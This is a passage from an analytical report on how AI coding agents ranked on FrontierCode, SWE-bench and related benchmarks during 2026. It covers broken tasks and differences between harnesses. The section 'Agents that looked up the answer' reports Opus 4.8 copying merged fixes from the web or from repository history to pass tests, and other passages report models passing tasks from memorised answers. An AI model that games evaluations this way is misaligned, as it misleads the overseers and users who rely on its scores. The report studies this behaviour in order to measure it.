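| GPT-5.5 | – | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.9 | 1.9 | – | – | 3.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

FrontierCode scores include partial credit, so these odds are approximate. Pass rates give similar results, with a ratio for GPT-5.5 of 2.2 on Diamond and 1.5 on Main.

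Opus's advantage over GPT-5.5 was no larger on FrontierCode Main or Extended than on SWE-bench Pro. The claim that FrontierCode separates these two models more sharply than SWE-bench does therefore depends on the 50 hardest tasks. The claim is better supported for Kimi, which did worse relative to Opus on all three FrontierCode sets than on Pro.

The largest change is between the two Opus models. Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 by 1 point on Verified, 4.9 on Pro and 8.2 on Diamond. The gain on Verified was smaller partly because there was little room left for improvement. Anthropic's results at different effort levels also suggest a bigger step than the 4.9 points on Pro. At its lowest effort, Opus 4.8 matched Opus 4.7's best result on Pro. On Diamond, Opus 4.8 reportedly beat Opus 4.7's best score even at low and medium effort.

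Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 depended less on effort on Pro than on Diamond, because Opus would have led on Pro at any effort setting. On both, its score peaked at xhigh and gained nothing from max.

### Why 69% and 13% are not comparable

Diamond and Pro differ in much more than whether they check quality, so subtracting Opus's 13.4% on Diamond from its 69.2% on Pro does not give the share of its code that works but that no maintainer would merge.

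FrontierCode can look harder or easier than SWE-bench Pro, depending on which FrontierCode tasks are compared. FrontierCode's Diamond set contains the hardest third of Cognition's tasks, while the Pro score covers that benchmark's whole public set. On FrontierCode's easiest third, Opus scored about 87%, well above its score on Pro.

FrontierCode gives the agent less detailed prompts than SWE-bench Pro does, and its tasks span more languages. SWE-bench Pro gives full credit to any patch that passes the tests, while FrontierCode takes marks off passing patches for smaller faults.

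Cognition could isolate the effect of the quality checks by reporting how many FrontierCode patches passed the hidden tests but failed another blocker. It has the data but has not published that figure. METR's March study is more useful on this point because maintainers judged patches for the same tasks that the tests had graded.

### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

Agreement with SWE-bench supports the June order only if SWE-bench ranks models well. OpenAI had decided by February 2026 that SWE-bench Verified no longer did, so GPT-5.5 has no score on it.

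OpenAI audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found two main faults. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required a particular implementation that the description didn't ask for. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the description never mentioned. One task from SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, came from a pull request that fixed three issues. The description covered only one of them but the tests checked all three, so models often fixed the described issue and still failed.

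A model can pass such a task if it learned the answer in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. One of them, from the web framework Django, required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description didn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1.

The audit found serious faults in about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. A model that solved all the other tasks and none of these would score about 83.6%. Opus 4.8 scored 88.6%, so it must have passed at least 25 of the faulty tasks on a typical run. It could have guessed or memorized the missing details, and some of the faults may not have made the tasks unsolvable. The top of the Verified table partly reflects how models handle faulty tasks, so the one-point difference between Opus 4.7 and 4.8 is very weak evidence about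 their programming ability.

### Faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement but withdrew that advice in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. By then, the best models' scores had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automated filter picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents built on Codex investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks and judged 249 broken. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so some of them may be faulty too.

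Some of the faults are trivial but still decide whether an agent passes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the description of a task from the book catalogue OpenLibrary asked for one space where the hidden test expected two, so an agent that followed the instructions would fail.

Other faults make tasks too easy because the tests let incomplete fixes pass. This was the main problem in 4.1% of the benchmark according to the agent review and 9.4% according to the engineers. Without these tasks, the two reviews flagged similar shares of the benchmark, 23.3% and 24.7%. Most of the remaining faults would tend to make the grader reject good work.

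OpenAI had a reason to dislike SWE-Bench Pro, since GPT-5.5 had trailed both Opus models on it, but an outsider had reached a similar result. The LessWrong post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* audited the whole set and found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests required details such as exact class names.

Unsolvable tasks lower every model's score and distort the comparison of odds. If no model could solve 24% of Pro's tasks, the highest possible score would be 76%. Opus 4.8 would then have failed only 8.9% of the solvable tasks and GPT-5.5 22.9%, and Opus's odds of success would be 3.0 times GPT-5.5's, rather than 1.6 times. With 15% unsolvable, the ratio would be 2.0. Models evidently pass some broken tasks, since the best score in July was above 76%, so these ratios are probably too high. Even so, a modest correction could remove the apparent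 difference between Pro and Diamond.

Memorised answers could affect the models' order. OpenAI put an asterisk beside its Pro results in April. Vellum's *Everything You Need to Know About GPT-5.5* says the asterisk refers to "evidence of memorization" in other labs' models. The same article says that Anthropic had checked subsets of the benchmark without the suspect tasks and found that its lead held. Anthropic's check concerned its own leading model, Opus 4.7.

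### Agents that looked up the answer

A model can find a fix during the test instead of remembering it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain measured how often this happened at Cursor, which sells an AI code editor and its own coding model, Composer 2.5. An AI auditor read 731 SWE-bench Pro attempts by Opus 4.8 at max effort, without knowing which had passed. It judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of the successful attempts.

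In 57% of all attempts, Opus found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost exactly. In 9%, it found the fix in the repository's stored history. Cursor then removed the history, blocked internet access except to a list of sites that supply software packages, and ran the test again. Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

Opus's score fell by 14 points, much less than the 63% might lead readers to expect. If it had been unable to solve any of the tasks whose fixes it copied, its score would have fallen by about 55 points. It evidently could solve most of them without help but copied the fixes when they were available.

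These figures don't mean that 63% of the successes behind Anthropic's own 69.2% score were copied. Anthropic's scores are closer to Cursor's results with access blocked than to its results with access open, including on SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of 300 problems in nine languages.

| Model and benchmark | Anthropic's score | Cursor, open access | Cursor, access blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 on Pro | 69.2% | 87.1% | 73.0% |
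| Opus 4.8 on Multilingual | 84.4% | 91.2% | 82.0% |
| Opus 4.7 on Multilingual | 80.5% | 84.8% | 80.5% |

Anthropic probably restricted its agents in some way, though the system card gives no details for these tests. The match could also be a coincidence, since the two companies used different harnesses and prompts. Jain notes that telling a model to work without stopping led to more attempts at copying.

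GPT models gained less from copying under open access than the newer Opus models did, and Opus 4.6 gained less than a point on either benchmark. On Multilingual, Opus 4.8 at max led GPT-5.5 at xhigh by 13.4 points with open access and 7.6 without it. Its lead over Opus 4.7 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.6, though the order of the three models stayed the same.

Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI, and it uses these results to promote private benchmarks like its own CursorBench. But it also reported that its model Composer 2.5 fell by 20.7 points on Pro, the largest drop in the study, so a deliberate slant against rivals is less likely.

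The finding also matters for FrontierCode. Cognition did not say whether agents had internet access in June. If they did, Opus 4.8 was probably more inclined than GPT-5.5 to look for the original pull request, which could have slightly inflated its lead.

### The same models in one harness

The Center for AI Safety tried to make the Pro comparison fairer by running different companies' models in the command-line harness Terminus-2 and hiding the stored fixes. It tested the generation before the June models, and the two leading companies switched places.

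| Model | Score reported by its maker | CAIS's score in Terminus-2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 57.7% | 50.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.4% | 56.7% |

GPT-5.4 led Opus 4.6 by 4.3 points in the companies' own figures, but Opus 4.6 led by 6.2 in the common harness. That 10.5-point swing is almost exactly the size of Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 on Pro, so differences in set-up could account for that whole lead.

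They may not have favoured Opus, though. The common harness helped the Anthropic model and hurt OpenAI's, so Opus 4.8's lead might have been larger there. Even in Codex, GPT-5.4 scored 54.7% in CAIS's test, three points below OpenAI's figure and two below CAIS's result for Opus 4.6.

Artificial Analysis got an even lower result for GPT-5.5. The model scored 31 on Pro when it ran in Codex, compared with the 58.6% OpenAI had reported, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 in Codex scored between 64 and 84 on the firm's other coding tests. The gap of nearly 28 points between the two Pro results is far larger than any gap between the five June models on that benchmark.

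### Other coding tests from those weeks

Opus 4.8 also led two less familiar tests. On one of them, APEX-SWE, it scored 45.3% at high effort, according to Mercor's *Claude Opus 4.8 tops APEX-SWE, places 2nd on APEX-Agents*. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.3 Codex, came second with 41.5%. Opus's lead came from tasks in diagnosing faults in running systems, where it was 10 points ahead. It came fourth on tasks in building and connecting systems, which are closer to FrontierCode's.

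The other was FrontierSWE, which has 17 tasks and gives an agent 20 hours for each. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.8 ranked first on both its average attempt and its best of five, with every model at xhigh effort. Opus 4.7 ranked third on both measures.

GPT-5.5 led Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, with 78.2%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 74.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 70.3% and Opus 4.7 at 66.1%. Its lead over Opus 4.8 is well within the margin of error for 89 tasks. Opus 4.8 also ran at high rather than maximum effort, and the fixed time limits penalise models that generate text slowly. GPT-5.5's 12-point lead over Opus 4.7 is harder to dismiss, and gives some support to their order on Diamond, where GPT-5.5 was narrowly ahead despite having clearly lost on Pro.

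The most serious challenge to Opus's first place comes from DeepSWE, the benchmark for which Datacurve had reported very few grading errors. Opus 4.8 scored 58% there and came second to GPT-5.5, according to a social media post reproduced on Backlist. In mid-June, Artificial Analysis replaced Pro with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index because some models had copied fixes from the repositories' histories. The change raised GPT-5.5 in Codex from 65 to 76 points and moved it past Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73.

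One explanation is that GPT-5.5 was at least as good as Opus 4.8 at writing code that works, but worse at writing code that maintainers would accept. This fits METR's finding that GPT-5 was weak on quality, and it would explain why GPT-5.5 did better on DeepSWE than on FrontierCode. But Opus 4.8 also led on SWE-bench Pro, which doesn't grade quality, so the explanation holds only if copying, broken tasks or differences in set-up produced that lead. One could test this directly by grading both models' FrontierCode patches on behaviour alone and seeing whether Opus 4.8 still came first.

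## How the ranking changed between June and December 2026

Opus 4.8's first place lasted about a day. Anthropic launched a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, no later than 9 June and published its FrontierCode scores at launch. Over the following months, newer models pushed Opus 4.8 well down the table. Cognition also changed the benchmark twice, which accounts for some of the movement.

### Claude Fable 5

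Fable 5 belongs to the more capable class of models that Anthropic had been holding back in May. According to Anthropic's system card, it scored 29.3% on Diamond and 46.3% on Main at xhigh effort, with pass rates of 30.2% and 48.8%. The Diamond score is more than double Opus 4.8's, and the Main score is 12 points higher. Anthropic also reported in its launch post that Fable 5 beat every other leading model even at medium effort.

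Some reports confused the two sets. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the 46.3% under the plain name "FrontierCode" and mentions only Diamond in its description. A reader who compared that figure with Opus 4.8's 13.4% would think Fable 5 had more than tripled the Diamond score. The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* gave the correct Diamond scores (29.3% for Fable 5, 13.4% for Opus 4.8 and 5.7% for GPT-5.5) but didn't name the set either. A third figure, about 31%, is for Diamond at max effort and is probably a pass rate, because Anthropic's chart of results by effort level shows pass rates instead of scores.

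Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 was statistically stronger than Opus's lead over GPT-5.5 had been. Fable 5 led by 15.9 points on Diamond, or about eight tasks' worth of credit, with a standard error of at most 8 points. Its lead was therefore at least about two standard errors, compared with 1.2 for Opus over GPT-5.5.

Most of the gain came on the hardest tasks. Fable 5's score works out to about 63% on the middle third of the tasks, 8 points higher than Opus 4.8's. On the hardest third, the difference was twice as large. On Diamond tasks, about one in three of Fable 5's patches met every blocker, compared with one in seven of Opus 4.8's.

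Fable 5's published FrontierCode score may slightly understate its ability. Anthropic tested it with safeguards that hand certain requests, mainly about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, to Opus 4.8. These safeguards interrupted 20.9% of attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, scored 88%. Anthropic doesn't report the share of FrontierCode attempts they interrupted, but the effect was probably small, because the two versions were only 0.3 points apart on SWE-bench Pro, which has similar tasks.

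Developers soon lost access to the new leader, because the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A Lawfare analysis of October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, dates the withdrawal to 12 June and the return to 1 July. For most of that time, Opus 4.8 was again the highest-ranked model on FrontierCode that ordinary developers could use.

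### Claude Sonnet 5 and a rival test of quality

On 30 June Cognition reported that Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic's cheaper line of models, had overtaken Opus 4.8 on Extended, with a score of 53.8% and a pass rate of 57.6%. Sonnet 5's passing patches therefore averaged about 93% of full credit, about the same as Opus 4.8's on Diamond and Main. If Opus 4.8's passing patches also averaged 93% on Extended, its pass rate there was about 56%, and Sonnet 5 scored higher because its patches met the blockers slightly more often.

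The lead was 2 points, or three tasks out of 150. Random variation between runs alone could give that gap a standard error of 2.6 points, so the two models were effectively tied.

A week later, a separate benchmark put Opus 4.8 clearly ahead of Sonnet 5. For each model, Senior SWE-Bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, reports a basic solve rate, which ignores taste and design preference, and a "tasteful" solve rate, which takes them into account. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gave the figures in the first two columns below. The third column divides the second by the first, assuming that every tasteful solution is also a basic one.

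| Model | Basic solve rate | Tasteful solve rate | Share of working solutions that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% | 44% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% | 28% |

GPT-5.5 solved the most tasks by a wide margin but came last of the four when taste was included in the score. This is the best support so far for the idea that code quality explains why GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.8 on DeepSWE but lost to it on FrontierCode. However, the reversal depends on the taste judge, and a judge that happened to prefer Claude's style would produce the same pattern.

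Opus 4.8's advantage over GPT-5.5 on tasteful solutions was 1.8 to 1 in odds, between its June advantages on FrontierCode Main (1.5) and Diamond (2.3).

### FrontierCode 1.1

The adjustments that Cognition had warned of on 30 June became FrontierCode 1.1. The new version was in use by 24 July, the earliest date on LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Main* page, which tracks scores and their sources.

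Three of the changes affect how to read the results, and the first concerns internet use. According to Epoch AI, an agent may still go online for legitimate purposes, but Cognition gives a run zero if it flags the agent for consulting a source that contains the solution. Cursor had dealt with the same problem on SWE-bench Pro by blocking nearly all internet access. Cognition's rule is closer to ordinary work, where agents read documentation online, but it depends on Cognition catching the runs in which an agent cheated without penalizing the others.

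Cognition also began to record the harness used for each score, which its June announcement had left out. Claude models ran in Claude Code, GPT models in Codex, Grok models in Grok Build and Cognition's own models in Devin. Moonshot's Kimi K3, a successor to K2.6, ran in mini-SWE-agent, and some Gemini and GLM models ran in a harness called Chisel. Because the harnesses differ, the ranking still compares combinations of model and harness rather than models alone.

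Finally, Cognition stopped reporting Diamond, the noisiest of the three sets and the one on which Opus 4.8's lead over GPT-5.5 had looked most impressive. Main, with 100 tasks, became the headline figure, and Extended became the second.

By 17 July Cognition had a live leaderboard, so it could add new models to the ranking without a separate announcement. The data file behind the leaderboard lists each model's harness and its scores at different effort levels. Epoch AI and LLM Reference both copied results from there, but outsiders still couldn't rerun the private tasks.

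### The rescored June models

The older models did much better under 1.1.

| Model | Main, June version | Main, 1.1 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% | 46.5% | +12.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 25.5% at xhigh | 43.0% | up to +17.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 42.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 38.5% | – |

Opus 4.8 stayed ahead of GPT-5.5, but its lead fell from 8.8 points to 3.5, and its advantage in odds fell from 1.5 to about 1.15. The standard error of the new gap could be as large as 7 points. At that size, two equally good models would finish at least 3.5 points apart about six times in ten. Rerunning the same 100 tasks could plausibly reverse the order by chance.

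The revision changed the top two models' scores by more than the June gap between them. A change in how Cognition ran or graded the tasks therefore affected the scores more than the choice between those two models did, which gives reason to doubt that the June figures measured mergeable work precisely.

The new internet rule can't explain the rise in scores, because it can only take credit away. A switch of harness is also an unlikely cause, since Cognition had already run Opus in Claude Code and GPT in Codex in June, although both products may have improved since then. Changes to the rubrics, prompts or time limits are the most likely explanation. If the June rubrics rejected good patches, the rise partly corrects an error, and Opus 4.8 had been denied deserved credit equivalent to about 12 tasks out of 100. If Cognition instead relaxed its standards, the June scores were fair by a stricter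 measure. The total scores are consistent with both explanations.

The reason GPT-5.5 gained more is less clear. Opus 4.8 may have lost more runs to the internet rule, since Cursor had found that it copied known fixes from the web more readily than GPT models did. To explain the whole 5.3-point narrowing, though, Opus would have to have lost 25 to 30 more of its 500 Main runs than GPT-5.5 did, counting only runs that otherwise passed. GPT-5.5 may also have missed the corrected blockers more often. And if Cognition reran both models, random variation between runs could give the change in the gap a standard error of about 4 points, so much of the narrowing may be due to chance.

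Cognition could separate these causes without revealing any tasks. It could regrade the June patches with the new rubrics to isolate the effect of grading, and it could publish how many runs it zeroed for each model.

Opus 4.8's 13.4% on Diamond, the hardest 50 tasks, was never revised, and the Main scores only limit what a revised score could be. In June, Opus's scores on the hardest and middle thirds of the tasks added up to 68.6, and under version 1.1 they add up to 93. If Main still contained the same tasks and neither third's score fell, Opus's new Diamond score could be anywhere from 13% to 38%. The same calculation gives GPT-5.5 a range of 6% to 41%. Opus could therefore still be far ahead on the hardest tasks, or GPT-5.5 could have caught up.

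The 1.1 results support one small part of the June order, GPT-5.5's narrow lead over Opus 4.7 on Diamond. GPT-5.5 had lost to Opus 4.7 on SWE-bench Pro, but under 1.1 it was ahead by 4.5 points on twice as many tasks as Diamond had. Sonnet 5 trailed Opus 4.8 by 3.8 points under 1.1. That doesn't prove that the revision reversed their order, because Cognition's earlier comparison covered Extended and this one covers Main.

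Scores from the two versions are easy to mix up. Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% under version 1.1, almost the same as Fable 5's 46.3% on Main in June, when Opus 4.8 was 12 points behind Fable 5.

### Claude Opus 5 and the best effort setting

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in late July. It scored 53.4% on Main, 6.9 points above Opus 4.8, and 63.6% on the full set, according to LLM Reference's *FrontierCode 1.1 Extended*. The two scores imply about 84% on the easiest 50 tasks.

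Opus 5 scored highest at medium effort, and its score fell at higher settings. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* notes that Anthropic sets the model's effort to high by default. A developer who kept the default would therefore have paid for more thinking and got somewhat worse results than the leaderboard showed.

In LLM Reference's copy of the October results, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6.1 Sol did best at medium, as Opus 5 had. But GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and Cognition's SWE-2 did best at max, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best at xhigh, so any single setting would have been unfair to some of them.

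Some of these peaks may be luck, since a strong model's scores at different effort settings can be within a point or two of each other. Extra effort could also lower scores on this benchmark in particular. A model that keeps working may tidy code that the task didn't mention and exceed a limit on patch size. It also has more time to search the web, and Jain at Cursor had noticed more copying when the prompt told a model not to stop. Under 1.1, finding the known solution online would turn a pass into a zero. Cognition could test both explanations by checking which blockers failed and how many runs it flagged at each effort level.

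### A crowded table by autumn

In September, Cognition entered its own model, SWE-2. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports that the model scored 50.0% on Main, less than a point behind Fable 5.1, and cost 64% less.

Cognition built SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that scored 44.2% on the same tasks. Cognition credits this training with gains of 5 to 6 points on many benchmarks. Some of the 5.8-point difference between the two models on FrontierCode could come from the harness, because SWE-2 ran in Devin and the leaderboard entry for Kimi K3 used mini-SWE-agent.

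By then the top of the table had become hard to read. These are the best models' 1.1 Main scores from the October leaderboard, with the setting that produced each.

| Model | Score | Harness | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | Claude Code | Medium |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | Codex | Max |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.1% | Claude Code | xhigh |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 50.9% | Claude Code | Medium |
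| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.2% | Codex | Medium |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | Devin | Max |
| GPT-6 Sol | 49.3% | Codex | Max |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.0% | Grok Build | High |

The first and eighth models were 6.6 points apart, which is less than one standard error in the worst case. By late October at least 13 models had scored higher than Opus 4.8, but the lowest of them, Meta's Muse Wonder, led it by only half a point.

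The best score had also nearly stopped rising. Opus 5.5 improved on Opus 5 by 1.2 points, after Opus 5 had gained almost 7 on Opus 4.8. Swyx had predicted in June that a model would reach 80% on Main within a year, but that score still looked distant. The slowdown could mean that models had stopped improving at this kind of work, or that the rubrics for the remaining tasks required something few solutions would contain.

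Results on other tests suggest that FrontierCode 1.1 understated real differences between models. SWE-2 was 3.3 points behind GPT-6 Astra on Main and 1.1 points behind on DeepSWE 1.1. On Terminal-Bench 4, a newer and harder set of command-line tasks, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Astra scored 57.9%. Fable 5.1, which had barely beaten SWE-2 on Main, scored 55.8%. Terminal-Bench 4 doesn't test the same skills, but a gap of about 30 points between models that had looked almost equal was a good reason to want harder tasks.

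### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition published a new set of tasks on 27 October. The human-written solutions change 67% more files and 89% more lines than those in version 1.1, in codebases that are 25% larger. The tasks come from 55% more repositories and include security patches and work to make programs faster. Cognition kept the grading method of the first version but wrote 43% more blockers.

Many of the additions test what Cognition calls thoroughness, which means that a solution must meet conditions the prompt doesn't state but the agent could infer from the instructions and the code. For example, a prompt might report a bug in one part of a program when the same bug exists in a parallel part. A maintainer would probably ask for both fixes, and FrontierCode 2.0 can fail a patch that fixes only the reported bug.

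Cognition contrasts this with a Terminal-Bench 4 task in which the agent must write a faster replacement for part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The task may be very difficult, but the agent hardly has to guess what the user wants, because the prompt lists the features to include and skip, describes the hidden checks, and requires code at least 5,000 times as fast as the original.

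Unstated requirements are a risk because they were one of the main faults OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified. The thoroughness criteria are fair only if a competent contributor would infer the same requirements from the code. Fixing the same bug elsewhere in the code seems to meet that standard. Other cases will be less clear, and maintainers may disagree about them.

Cognition tightened its audits of prompts, solutions and criteria. The reference solution now differs from the project's own fix in 80% of tasks, up from 60%. During one automated audit, an agent found a security hole in code that a project had merged, which is a good reason not to treat merged code as the correct answer. Cognition reported the hole to the maintainers.

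### How the spread widened

Every model that Cognition listed for both versions scored lower on 2.0, but the weaker ones fell much further.

| Model | 1.1 Main | 2.0 | Change in points | Share of the 1.1 score kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | −9.1 | 83% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | −10.5 | 80% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | −19.0 | 60% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | −21.2 | 55% |
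| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | −22.7 | 52% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | −26.1 | 48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | −24.6 | 44% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | −26.5 | 40% |

The gap between the highest and lowest scores grew from 10.7 points to 27.8. Lower scores, which make ratios look larger, did not cause this change, since Opus 5.5's odds of success were 1.5 times Kimi K3's on FrontierCode 1.1 and 3.9 times on 2.0.

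The extra blockers alone probably didn't cause this. If a model had the same chance of meeting each blocker, independently of the others, then with 43% more blockers its new pass rate would be its old one raised to the power 1.43. Using scores in place of pass rates, that predicts about 42% for Opus 5.5 and 31% for Kimi K3. Opus did slightly better than predicted and Kimi far worse. Real blockers aren't independent, so the calculation is crude, but it suggests that something about the new tasks was especially hard for lower-ranked models. Larger changes and unstated requirements are the most plausible explanations. Cognition could separate the two effects by scoring the models without the thoroughness criteria.

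SWE-2 fell from third to sixth among these eight models, but its weakness on the new tasks seems to come from its base model, Kimi K3. K3 lost nearly the same number of points, and SWE-2's lead over it went from 5.8 points to 6.2. The gains from Cognition's training and harness on 1.1 carried over to the new tasks, which is evidence against Cognition having tuned SWE-2 to the old benchmark.

Apart from SWE-2, the order hardly changed. DeepSeek and Kimi, which had been 0.3 points apart at the bottom, swapped places. The new tasks mostly widened differences that were already faintly visible in the 1.1 results.

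Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 2.7 points, but even a set of 150 tasks could leave a standard error of nearly 6 points, so the results don't establish which model was first. Grok 4.7 scored 14 points below Astra, a gap that is much more likely to be real.

Cognition plotted each model's score against its average cost per attempt, at list prices. Opus 5.5 was the best choice at the expensive end, and smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI were the best choices at lower cost. Cognition singled out GPT-6.1 Sol as especially strong for its price, as it had done with GPT-5.5 in June.

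### The leaders in December

Opus 5.5 leads Cognition's October table for FrontierCode 2.0 with 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra. The four companies named in the June headline results appear in the same order (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Moonshot), all with new models.

That table predates the strongest models available in December. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Google released Gemini 4 Neon. *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) ranked the three in that order on general capability, and found that Neon matched Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 as a coding agent at about half the cost per task. Google may therefore be much closer to the top than Argon's 26.3% suggests, though the Senior SWE-Bench results show that a model can lead on working code and still fall behind when a benchmark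 grades the code's quality.
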